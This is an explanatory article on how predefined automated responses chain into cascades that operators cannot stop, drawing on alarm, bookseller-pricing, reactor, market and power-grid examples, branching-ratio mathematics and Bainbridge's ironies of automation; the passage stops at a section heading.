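# How automated responses to human actions chain into cascades that operators cannot stop

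## What an interaction-driven cascade is

An interaction-driven cascade is a chain of automatic actions that starts with a human action and continues because each system's action triggers another's. The systems follow rules their designers set in advance, and nobody makes a new decision between steps. Such chains occur in share trading, electricity supply, computer services and military alert systems.

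An invented example with two cars parked side by side shows the smallest case. Each car has an alarm that sounds for thirty seconds after a knock or a loud noise, and each siren takes ten seconds to reach full volume. Someone squeezes past the first car and bumps it. Its alarm starts, and after ten seconds it is loud enough to trip the second car's alarm. When the first alarm stops and re-arms, the second is at full volume and trips it again at once. By the time the second stops, the first is loud enough to trip it again. The alarms keep setting each other off long after the passer-by has left, until an owner comes with a key or a battery runs flat.

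Four parts of this story recur in every such case. The first is the human action, which here is the bump. The second is the predefined response, an action that a system takes by a rule fixed before the event, without a fresh human decision. Each siren is a predefined response. Whatever sets off the response is its trigger, and the noise level at which the alarm fires is its threshold. The third part is the coupling, the link by which one system's action reaches another. Here the coupling is sound, but in other settings it is a price, a voltage or a radar signal. The fourth part is the loop, which closes when the second car's response reaches the first car. A row of dominoes has the first three parts but no loop, so it stops when the dominoes run out.

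The pattern does not need machines. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, describe a dinner party that one of them attended. The host came from a culture in which a guest should never have an empty plate, and the guest from one in which it is rude to leave food. So the guest kept finishing the food, and the host kept bringing more. The cycle ended when the author worked out what was happening and explained each person's rule to the other. Both rules were reasonable, but neither person could see the problem from their own position.

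*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, which can amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. Negative feedback dampens a change, as when a room warms up, the thermostat cuts the heating, and the room cools again. In positive feedback, a change leads to more change in the same direction, as when noise leads to more noise. A cascade is a chain in which one system's response triggers the responses of others. Escalation is growth in the size or severity of the responses from one round to the next. The two car alarms cascade without escalating, since neither siren gets any louder. With thirty such cars parked along the street, the number of sirens may grow with each round. Whether it does depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance,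 and on the branching ratio, the average number of further responses that one response directly triggers.

In a cascade, one system's action triggers another's, so many systems acting at the same moment are not necessarily a cascade. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies that each control their customers' appliances and car chargers remotely. Each company correctly calculates that electricity is cheapest in the early morning, and they all switch the devices on at 2 a.m. The companies are responding to the same signal rather than to each other. The surge could then start a cascade if it pushed grid equipment past the thresholds at which protective devices disconnect it.

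### When every part works as designed

Nothing is broken in the alarm example. A mechanic who examined either car would find a sensor that responds to noise and a siren that sounds for thirty seconds, as described in the manual. This is the feature of the pattern that people find hardest to accept after an accident, when they naturally look for a part that failed.

Safety engineers have noted for some time that accidents can come from fully operational components that interact in an unsafe way (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, 2011). *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) states that good behaviour by the components does not always produce good behaviour by the whole, so an assessor has to judge the effects at the level of the whole. A manufacturer can therefore test its own product thoroughly and still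 learn little about how it will behave alongside another company's. Chiodo and Müller describe two self-driving cars from different makers that meet head-on. One car's avoidance rule is to veer left and the other's is to veer right. Either rule would have worked against a car that kept straight on, but together they send both cars to the same side of the road.

Three other kinds of trouble can look much the same from outside.

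One way to tell an interaction-driven cascade from a single machine's malfunction is to imagine replacing all the other automated systems with patient human beings and ask whether the failure would continue. A car alarm with no other alarm near it, for example, sounds once and stops. In August 2012, by Chiodo and Müller's account, a technician at the trading firm Knight Capital forgot to copy new code to a server, and the firm's software stopped recording completed orders as complete. It therefore placed them again and again, and the firm lost $460 million in about 45 minutes. Chiodo and Müller count this as a case of algorithms colliding because several of the firm's own programs interacted in an unintended way. This applies the idea rather broadly, since Knight's software would have gone on placing orders even in a market full of human traders.

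A deliberate attack can also trigger a cascade. A thief might bump the first car on purpose to draw a guard away from a warehouse, and the alarms would respond just as they did to the clumsy passer-by. The attack and the cascade need different remedies, because catching the thief does nothing about the alarms and some cascades start by accident.

The last is escalation that people choose, round by round. Two shopkeepers who undercut each other every morning are in a positive feedback loop that may ruin them both, but on any morning either could decide to leave the price alone. The boundary is less clear when software advises the people choosing. Chiodo and Müller point out that software which only advises commanders on the use of force can still move them towards unnecessary escalation by small steps. If an officer has only a few seconds and approves whatever the screen recommends, the human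 decision is mostly nominal, and the response is in practice close to predefined.

### Why designers fix responses in advance

People have good reasons to build systems that act without asking first, and anyone who proposes bringing back human approval for every action has to consider its drawbacks.

Speed is the most obvious reason to automate a response. Chiodo and Müller mention the rods that drop into a nuclear reactor to absorb radiation when the reaction rises too fast, and the switches that cut the current in a house when there is an electrical fault. Both work automatically because people are too slow. A car can get into a collision in under 0.2 seconds, which is less than human reaction time. In these cases, the response must be fast because the physical process is fast. Competition can also require speed. Hammond and colleagues observe that it forces trading firms to use automated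 agents that act much faster than their human overseers. Regulators may be able to slow trading, because its pace depends partly on the rules under which firms trade, but they cannot slow down an electric shock.

Automated rules also make responses more reliable. A rule gives the same response at any hour, whoever is on duty. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* explains that people under pressure tend to settle on a first guess about what is wrong and, after a few results that fit, forget that it was a guess. Later evidence against it then looks mysterious to them. A well-chosen rule avoids this mistake, but only in situations its designer thought of.

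The third reason is credible commitment, which means making a promise or threat that others believe because the person who made it can no longer back out. For example, a time lock on a bank vault gives robbers little reason to threaten the manager, but only because they know the manager cannot open it before morning. The lock would also stop the manager from freeing someone shut inside. Hammond and colleagues count difficulty in making credible commitments as a risk, because parties who cannot bind themselves may miss agreements that would benefit both, but they also list rigidity and mistaken commitments among the dangers of being able to commit.

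All of these gains come from removing the moment when a person could hesitate. That is clearly worth it for the reactor rods. It becomes a problem when one system's immediate response triggers another system, because the whole chain then runs without a pause, and no single designer decided that it should.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The best-known theory of accidents of this general kind began with the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979 Charles Perrow, an American sociologist of organisations, was asked to write a position paper on the accident. As Perrow (2012) recalls in *Getting to Catastrophe*, he concluded that the trouble lay in how the plant's parts connected. In 1984 he extended the argument to other risky technologies in *Normal Accidents*.

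The theory rests on two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity, in Dulac and colleagues' summary, is the potential for components to interact in unplanned and unexpected ways, producing sequences of events that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others, so the effects of an unexpected interaction spread before anyone understands them. A system is not tightly coupled, according to Ohio University's review, if everything happens slowly on the scale of human thinking.

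Three Mile Island had both. According to the same review, two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped, probably because a small leak, perhaps a cup of water, had caused a false control signal. The emergency pumps started automatically, but valves that workers had closed for maintenance two days earlier blocked the water. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have shown that the valves were closed. The reactor shut itself down, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let coolant out. The valve then stuck open, while a light on the control panel indicated that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The review puts all four failures within the first thirteen seconds. Coolant drained for 140 minutes, and the loss came to about a third of the core's capacity. Later the operators cut back the emergency water injection, following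 a standard procedure meant to protect the plumbing, and this deprived the core of water.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the character of the system, however rarely they happen. Ohio University's review quotes his comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He applied the term only to accidents that happen even though everyone tries hard to play safe. He therefore excluded Chernobyl and Fukushima, whose operator admitted in 2012 that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

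Perrow argues that added safety devices do not necessarily help, because they add complexity. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow recommends modular design, in which a failure in one module does not spread to the rest. He thinks society should give up dangerous systems that do not allow this, including existing nuclear plants.

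Perrow's accidents begin with failures, such as a stuck valve, inside a plant that usually belongs to one organisation, whereas the two car alarms have different owners and can cascade without any failure. His account of why people lose control still applies to the alarms, as does his advice to look at the connections between parts.

It is unclear whether the theory can be tested. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, compare Perrow's chart of industries with their accident records and find a poor match. The chart places nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and commercial flying was very safe. It places manufacturing in the opposite corner, though oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. They argue that the mismatch arises partly because Perrow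 defines his terms loosely and rates whole industries, when coupling is a property of particular designs. Perrow conceded a "possible circularity" because he may have judged an industry's coupling partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents.

Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that the perspective does not appear to be falsifiable. A long record without a normal accident does not rule out a future one, and an analyst can draw the boundary of "the system" so that a given event does or does not count as a normal accident. They still think engineers should learn the perspective. Hopkins is more critical in *The limits of normal accident theory*, where he says the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and is of little use for policy.

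These objections seriously weaken the claim that accidents in certain industries are inevitable. They weaken the two concepts much less, provided that one applies them to a specific design. An engineer can measure and change how long a disturbance takes to travel from one part to the next. Leveson and colleagues give the example of air traffic control, which designers deliberately kept loosely coupled by dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping ample distance between aircraft, so that controllers have time to correct a mistake. They add that loose coupling often reduces efficiency, which explains why designers do not choose it everywhere. Silvast and Kelman's point about boundaries remains a problem for cascades between separately owned systems. Each alarm maker can truthfully report that its system had no accident, because the accident is visible only when someone treats the whole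 street as one system.

### Newer names for the pattern

Chiodo and Müller call this "algorithmic collision", by which they mean harmful interactions between automated systems, especially where the systems are not built to detect each other or the people who deploy them do not know what else is running. Algorithms that are safe in isolation can become a problem in this way. The term is easy to misread as algorithmic *collusion*, in which systems work together to get around rules or restrictions. Chiodo and Müller treat collusion as a special case with its own research field.

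Chiodo and Müller also count the possible interactions between systems. Among *N* systems there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 20 systems make 190 pairs and 10 systems make only 45. Halving the number of systems therefore removes about three quarters of the possible interactions. This is a crude measure of risk, since most pairs of systems in the world are not coupled at all, and Chiodo and Müller accept that not all interactions add to the risk equally. They call their work an early concept paper and support it with examples rather than measured rates.

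Hammond and colleagues use the broader term "destabilising dynamics" in their work on groups of AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that choose and carry out actions by themselves. The term covers feedback loops (the best-known example is the 2010 flash crash in US share prices), endless cycles, chaos (where tiny differences at the start lead to wholly different outcomes) and abrupt shifts in the behaviour of a whole system. Hammond and colleagues describe such a group with equations for how its variables change over time. If the agents do not adapt, the variables are their actions and the state of their surroundings, while their strategies stay fixed. If the agents learn, their strategies become variables too, and more can go wrong. Car alarms do not adapt, so anyone who has the manuals for two of them can work out on paper what the pair will do.

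## How one automated response sets off the next

In the spring of 2011, Amazon's website listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book on developmental biology, at more than a million dollars each, while used copies started at $35.54. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose lab wanted a spare copy, checked the page every day until he worked out the rule behind each price. He explained both rules in a blog post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in full as *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

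Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Eisen concluded that both sellers were using pricing programs. He supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one elsewhere if it made a sale, so its price had to cover that purchase. Bordeebook had far more good reviews than most sellers and could hope that a buyer would pay extra for them. Both rules make sense against a competitor who sets prices by hand, but neither had an upper limit.

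The loop gain is the product of the two factors, 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and three rounds doubled them. Eisen's figures fit this closely. The lower price was $1,730,045.91 when his lab first looked, and applying the two rules for ten rounds from there gives a price within $40 of the highest he recorded, $23,698,655.93. He said there was one round a day, but the lower price rose by 61%, equivalent to two rounds, between his first two readings, which were a day apart.

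Eisen saw only the end of the climb. If the price started at an ordinary $100, it took about 52 rounds to reach the peak, or about seven weeks at one round a day. The starting price makes little difference, since starting at $50 would have added only three rounds.

The prices peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much. Eisen inferred that somebody had finally noticed. That person presumably changed profnath's rule as well as its price, because the old rule would have raised profnath's price to $134.74 and restarted the climb.

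With slightly different rules, the prices would have settled. If profnath had cut 10% off its rival's price and bordeebook had added a flat $5 to profnath's, the loop gain would have been 0.9, and from any starting point the prices would have settled at $45 for profnath and $50 for bordeebook. If someone had then pushed them up by $10, a tenth of the remaining error would have disappeared with each round. But neither seller could have told from its own rule alone whether prices would settle or keep rising. With profnath's factor at 0.9983, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% was enough to make prices rise without limit.

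### Counting the responses

Each price change in Eisen's case triggered exactly one other, so the branching ratio was 1 and only the prices grew. In many other cascades, every response is the same size and the number of responses grows. For example, a switch either disconnects a power line or doesn't, so a cascade of disconnections grows only when more switches trip.

The branching ratio, *n*, is the average number of further responses that one response triggers. Those responses trigger *n*² more on average, and *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) gives the average size of the *k*th generation as *n*^*k*. If *n* is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the one before, and the average total, counting the event that started the cascade, is 1 + *n* + *n*² + … = 1/(1 − *n*). *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) gives this sum for messages on a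 futures exchange. The total is 2 events for *n* = 0.5, 10 for *n* = 0.9 and 100 for *n* = 0.99. If *n* is 0.9, an engineer who makes every device in the system a tenth more sensitive may therefore make the average cascade ten times as large.

The engineer might not notice for a long time, because the typical case can be far from the average. The table assumes that the number of responses each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events.

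| Branching ratio | Average number of events | Triggers that lead to nothing further | Half of all cascades are no larger than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 1 event |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 2 events |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 2 events |

When *n* is 0.99, half of all cascades consist of one or two events, and a few very large ones raise the average to 100. An operator who sees a run of small incidents therefore learns very little about whether *n* is 0.9 or 0.99.

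When *n* is above 1, each generation is larger on average than the one before, and in the mathematical model a single event has some chance of starting a cascade that never ends. Under the same Poisson assumption, about 82% of cascades started by a single event still die out by themselves when *n* is 1.1, and about 42% do when *n* is 1.5. A system with *n* well above 1 can therefore pass several tests in a row.

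Every real cascade eventually runs out of something, such as alarms that have not yet gone off or cash to trade with. As responders drop out, *n* falls. If a response triggers 1.5 others at the start, it triggers only 0.75 once half the possible responders have fired, and the cascade then dwindles. In the simplest case, where any response can reach any responder and each responder fires only once, a cascade that takes off at *n* = 1.5 stops after setting off about 58% of the responders.

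### How delay sets the pace

The branching ratio determines how many responses there will be but not how soon. For that one also needs the response delay, *d*. After *k* steps there are *n*^*k* responses per step. Setting this equal to some number *N* and solving for *k* gives ln *N* / ln *n* steps, so the time to reach *N* responses per step is

*t* = *d* · ln *N* / ln *n*.

The same formula gives the 52 rounds in the Amazon case when the loop gain replaces *n* and the ratio of the final price to the first price replaces *N*.

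With *n* = 1.5 and *N* = 1,000, the formula gives 17 steps. If each step takes 0.1 seconds, the cascade takes 1.7 seconds and finishes before anyone has read the first alert. The same cascade with a one-day delay per step takes 17 days, which gives people time to meet and discuss it.

Because the time needed grows with the logarithm of the target, reaching a million responses per step takes only twice as long as reaching a thousand, 34 steps instead of 17. This also makes early warnings less useful than they seem. An alarm triggered at 100 responses per step, a tenth of the size that matters, sounds when two thirds of the time has passed. With steps of 0.1 seconds, that leaves operators a little under 0.6 seconds.

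A longer delay *d* and a lower branching ratio *n* both give operators more time. Doubling *d* only doubles the time, but lowering *n* from 1.5 to 1.05 increases the number of steps from 17 to about 142. If *n* is below 1, the average cascade shrinks from the start.

The formula assumes that every response takes equally long. When delays vary, activity grows faster than the formula predicts from the average delay, because quick responders trigger others before the slow ones act. Sornette gives the growth rate for one common pattern, in which delays become exponentially rarer as they get longer. The rate is (*n* − 1) divided by the average delay. With *n* = 1.5 and an average delay of 0.1 seconds, activity multiplies by 1,000 in about 1.4 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds when all delays are equal. He also points out that this kind of growth, however fast, stays finite over any finite period.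 Writers on the subject often describe a branching ratio above 1 as an "explosion", but mathematicians use that word for infinitely many events before a fixed moment.

### Thresholds and shared settings

The branching ratio depends on how far each response moves the signal and on how many other devices have thresholds within that distance, so no single device determines it.

Suppose a car park has 100 cars and, for simplicity, each siren adds one unit of noise everywhere in it. If the alarms' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 200 units, there is one threshold for every two units. Each siren then sets off half an alarm on average, so *n* is 0.5 and a bumped car leads to an average of two sirens, including its own. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 50 units, there are two for every unit, so *n* is 2 and most bumps will set off a large share of the alarms.

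If every alarm instead has the same threshold of 10 units, nine sirens sounding at once set off no others, but a tenth sets off the remaining 90 together. An attendant who had seen nine alarms sound without triggering more would reasonably have thought the car park safe.

Identical thresholds usually arise because customers leave the factory setting alone, several firms buy the same software, or engineers follow the same standard. This requires no coordination, and there was none among Chiodo and Müller's electricity companies.

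Staggering the thresholds to prevent a cascade can make one more likely if the spread is small. If the average threshold stays at 10 units but the alarms are spread evenly between 0 and 20, there are five thresholds for every unit. A single bump is then very likely to set off the whole car park, which it could not do when all the thresholds were identical. To bring *n* below 1, the thresholds have to range over more than 100 units, which is the noise of all the sirens together.

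Duncan Watts (2002), in *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks*, found a similar effect of varied thresholds among responders that react only to their neighbours in a network. In his model, each member switches state once a certain fraction of its neighbours have switched. With a threshold of 18%, one switched neighbour is enough to tip a member with five neighbours (20%) but not a member with six (17%). A single switch can spread widely only if enough of the easily tipped members are linked to one another.

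Large cascades happen when the network has neither very few links nor very many. With very few, the network splits into disconnected groups, and a cascade cannot leave the group where it began. When there are very many, a single neighbour is too small a fraction of any member's neighbours to tip it. Watts found that near the upper end of the range in between, nearly every trigger dies out, but a rare one of the same kind spreads through almost the whole network. He also found that more varied thresholds made large cascades easier to start, because some members then tip as soon as one neighbour does.

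Whether more connections make a system of machines safer depends on how each machine responds to its neighbours. In Watts's model, extra links eventually protect a member because it responds to the fraction of its neighbours that have changed state. A car alarm responds to the total noise around it, so an alarm within earshot of more cars is more likely to be set off.

### When the survivors take on the load

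In some systems, when one part switches itself off, the others have to take over its work. For example, three pumps might each move 100 litres a second and switch off automatically at 140 to protect their motors. If one stops, the other two have to move 150 each, so they switch off too. With four such pumps, the loss of one would raise the other three to 133, and they would keep running. In general, a group of *m* equal pumps survives the loss of one if each has spare capacity of at least 1/(*m* − 1) of its normal load, which is a half for three pumps and a third for four.

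Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai (2002), in *Cascade-Based Attacks on Complex Networks*, extended this idea to whole networks. They defined the load on each point as the number of shortest routes that pass through it, and gave each point a capacity somewhat above its normal load. Then they removed one point, recalculated the routes, removed every point that was now over its capacity, and repeated the last two steps until nothing more failed. The damage depended heavily on how unequal the loads were. In networks where a few points carried most of the traffic, removing one of the busiest could bring down a large part of the network, while removing a point at random rarely did much.

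The new overload can also appear far from the original failure, wherever the next-shortest routes run. An operator who watches only the neighbours of the failed part would miss it. The branching ratio can rise as the cascade goes on, because fewer and fewer working parts carry the same load, whereas the car park gradually runs out of alarms to set off.

The model is a simplification. Electricity, for example, divides among all the available paths instead of taking only the shortest. Motter and Lai's results are better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of any particular blackout.

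### Measuring the ratio in markets

Nobody can read a branching ratio off a real system directly, because events do not come with labels that show what triggered them. Researchers have to infer it from timing. The usual tool is the Hawkes process, a statistical model that seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, events arrive from outside at a background rate μ, and every event raises the rate of further events for a while. In its simplest form the rate at time *t* is

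λ(*t*) = μ + *n*β Σ e^(−β(*t* − *t*ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier events *t*ᵢ and 1/β is the memory time, after which an event has mostly lost its influence. The researcher looks for the values of μ, *n* and β that make the recorded times most probable.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied the model to the E-mini S&P 500, a Chicago-traded futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. They counted each change in the mid-price, the point halfway between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell, as an event. They used 24.3 million events from January 1998 to August 2010 and fitted the model separately to windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. The branching ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000, climbed to 0.6 by 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. The formula 1/(1 − *n*) gives an average of 1.4 price changes per outside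 event in the early period, counting the event itself, and between 3.3 and 5 in the later one.

They attributed the rise to automated trading, which grew greatly over the same years. To check that they had not merely measured busier markets, they kept the number of price changes in each day but randomized their times, and the high estimates disappeared.

The branching ratio behaved differently on two bad days in 2010. On 27 April, prices fell after a rating agency downgraded Greek debt, and the ratio stayed at its usual level. On 6 May, the day of the flash crash, the price fall and trading volume were similar, but the ratio rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95, which corresponds to 20 price changes for each outside event. The difference is suggestive, but two days chosen for being extreme cannot show how often the ratio jumps without a crash.

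These figures include human reactions as well as predefined responses. A price change may follow from a program's rule or from a trader who saw the last change and panicked, and the model does not distinguish between them. The fit also does not establish that one change caused another. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, states that excitation in such a model means that another event becomes more likely after the first, which is a matter of prediction, not causation.

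### Whether markets sit at the critical point

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, analysed mid-price changes in the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found instead that the branching ratio had stayed close to 1 throughout. If so, markets had always been close to runaway activity, and automation was not the cause.

The two teams differed mainly over how long a price change goes on influencing the market. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that the influence fades exponentially, and they fitted their model to windows of no more than half an hour. Hardiman and colleagues let the influence fade much more slowly and fitted two months at a time, so that a price change could still have effects days later. To show that this explained the disagreement, they simulated markets whose true ratio was exactly 1 and whose quickest reactions became faster over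 the years. Filimonov and Sornette's method, applied to the simulated data, gave a ratio below 1 that rose steadily from 1998, much like the published curve. On this account, reactions that once took hours had moved into the half-hour window, and the total had not changed. Both teams agree that short-term triggering has increased.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013) responded with a simulation in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. They generated events that did not trigger one another, so the true ratio was 0, but let the background rate shift from time to time. The fitted model gave a ratio close to 1.

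A busy spell with an outside cause looks just like a cascade, as a relation that Hardiman and colleagues themselves derive shows. When events are counted in long windows, the variance of the counts divided by their mean equals 1/(1 − *n*)², where *n* is the branching ratio. *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) uses this relation to estimate *n* quickly. Suppose that events are independent, but that half the windows are quiet, with 100 events on average, and half are busy, with 300. The mean is 200 and the variance is 10,200, or 51 times the mean. The formula then gives *n* = 0.86, although no event triggered another.

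The two methods err in opposite directions. Short windows miss slow triggering, and Filimonov and Sornette said in 2012 that their figures were probably too low for this reason. Estimates from long windows can be too high because they mix quiet periods with frantic ones. Hardiman and colleagues corrected for the usual rhythm of the trading day, but that doesn't remove the differences between calm and panicky weeks within two months of trading.

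Later studies tried to avoid both errors by using long windows and letting the background rate vary by an amount chosen with a statistical criterion. With this method, Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, strongly rejected a ratio of 1 for the markets they examined. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, did the same for the E-mini and euro–dollar trading. Their estimates hardly depended on window length and were usually far from 1. Assuming a constant background rate made little difference in windows of up to two hours but raised the estimate by as much as 0.3 in windows of several days, enough to turn 0.7 into 1.

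The case against a permanent ratio of 1 is therefore fairly strong, though Sornette is an author of nearly all the work behind it. Some newer work still finds high ratios. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) examines 2,787 electricity contracts and reports a market close to the critical point in both normal and stressed conditions. Stress raised the ratio by only 0.0025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rising ratio warns of trouble.

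The raw data are also in doubt. Lee studied eight heavily traded US stocks between November 2016 and December 2017, using a feed that combines quotes from more than a dozen exchanges. These quotes reach the feed at slightly different moments, so a single price move often appears as two changes less than a millisecond apart. About half of all recorded changes in such stocks involved one of these brief intermediate states. The model treats two changes this close together as one triggering the other. When Lee counted a change only if the new price lasted at least a millisecond, the estimated triggering within one second fell to about a third. She recommends reporting how much triggering happens within one second or ten seconds, because those amounts can be estimated much more reliably than the total. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) reaches a related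 conclusion mathematically, that a finite record provides far more information about triggering over the timescales it covers than about the full ratio, and therefore about the ratio's distance from 1.

Sornette has since asked whether the ratio is constant at all. In his simulations, a system's ratio was usually 0.65 but rose to 1.35 for a short period, lasting eight times the memory time. A standard fit that assumed a constant ratio typically gave 0.96, although the true average over time was 0.79. In 86% of the simulated records, the fit could not rule out a ratio of exactly 1. An estimate just below 1 may thus come from a system that is comfortably stable most of the time but briefly out of control, and those brief periods matter far more for cascades than the average does.

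His method for finding such periods does well on simulated data. He also tried it on the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea, where its reconstruction agreed with what health workers had learned by tracing contacts. Markets have no equivalent of contact tracing, so the method can't be checked that way there.

### Measuring the ratio on power lines

Records of power-line outages are in some ways better material. They contain far fewer events, each event is a physical disconnection, and protective equipment acting by a fixed rule causes many of them. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, used nine years of outages on a system of about 200 lines. They estimated how much outages propagate on average, then used that estimate and the number of initial outages to predict the distribution of the total number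 of outages. Dobson (2012), in *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages From Utility Data*, took the same approach and also studied how the total depends on propagation as the cascade proceeds. This matters because the later stages of a blackout may spread more readily than the first, as with the overloaded pumps.

The branching ratio is simple to calculate once someone has sorted the outages into those that started a cascade and those that followed. If a record contained 1,000 initial outages and 250 later ones, the ratio would be 250 divided by 1,250, or 0.2. Sorting them is difficult because when two lines fail within a minute of each other, one failure may have caused the other, or the same storm may have brought down both. An analyst who goes by timing alone will count the second storm outage as propagation, just as a burst of outside news can be counted as triggering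 in a market.

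## Why operators struggle to stop a cascade

Whether operators can stop a cascade depends on how fast it grows relative to their intervention time. This is the time they need to notice the problem, diagnose its cause, decide what to do and act, plus the time the action takes to work.

Suppose a washing-machine hose splits while the owner is in the garden. He comes in ten minutes later and notices the water. He needs two minutes to find out that it comes from the machine and not the sink, and another minute to decide whether to shut off the water for the whole building, which would annoy his neighbours. The valve is in a locked cupboard that takes him three minutes to open, and the pipes drain onto the floor for another minute after he closes the valve. Water runs for 17 minutes in total, and turning the valve takes only a few seconds of that.

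If a cascade doubles every *D* minutes and operators take *T* minutes to intervene, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) in that time. Over 17 minutes, prices that double every three days, like those of the two booksellers on Amazon, rise by less than 0.3%, while a cascade that doubles every minute grows about 131,000-fold. Cutting the 17 minutes to ten would reduce that to about 1,000-fold, so better training and equipment can make a large difference at this speed. They make hardly any difference when the doubling time is a fraction of a second. Even the 24 seconds of the decisive sequence in the Iberian blackout of April 2025 are too short for most of the steps in an intervention.

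Operators can also fail to stop a cascade that grows slowly. Either bookseller could have ended the climb in prices on any day for about seven weeks by typing in a new one, but apparently neither checked.

Operators can take a long time to stop a system when their tools for stopping it depend on the system itself. In 2021, for example, an outage at Facebook locked engineers out of the tools they needed. Some newer designs have a similar weakness. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 academic designs for share-trading programs built on large language models. None of the 15 papers describes a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the model's next answer. The review also cites a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for their AI models or protocols for reporting failures.

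The delay before an action takes effect is easy to overlook. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut itself down within seconds, but its core kept producing heat and still needed cooling. In a cascade, an operator's stop may prevent new triggers while responses already under way still arrive. Once a cascade with branching ratio *n* has run for several generations, the next generation is about *n* − 1 times the size of all previous generations combined. With *n* = 1.5, stopping one generation too late therefore makes the total about 50% larger.

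### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation makes people slower to notice and diagnose trouble. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These are mostly the rare and difficult cases, and automation has removed the routine work in which operators would have learned to handle them.

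One reason operators struggle is that manual skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of watching an automatic controller, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. If he takes over and the output starts to swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction.

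An operator diagnosing a fault also needs a picture of what the process has been doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that people who control a plant by hand may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

Operators cannot overcome this difficulty by watching more closely. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where little happens. A traditional remedy is to make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

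A good controller can also hide a failure in its early stages. If a tank has a slow leak, an automatic valve can keep the level constant by letting in more liquid. The level gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be too large for anyone to correct by hand. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor unusual movements in the things they control.

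In her view, whether people or automation should stop a plant depends on how quickly it can fail. Operators can shut down a process by hand if it can safely wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. When a failure takes only a few seconds, as it may in a pressurised-water reactor, she held that the plant needs a reliable automatic response. She thought nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. When a failure develops at an intermediate speed, operators can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator.

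Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, and written procedures don't cover one either, so the operator has to work out what to do. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

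Bainbridge supported this argument with other people's studies rather than her own experiments. She was also writing about systems that usually have one owner and one control room. In a cascade between companies, operators may understand their own plant very well but know nothing about the system that keeps triggering it.

### Experiments on taking over

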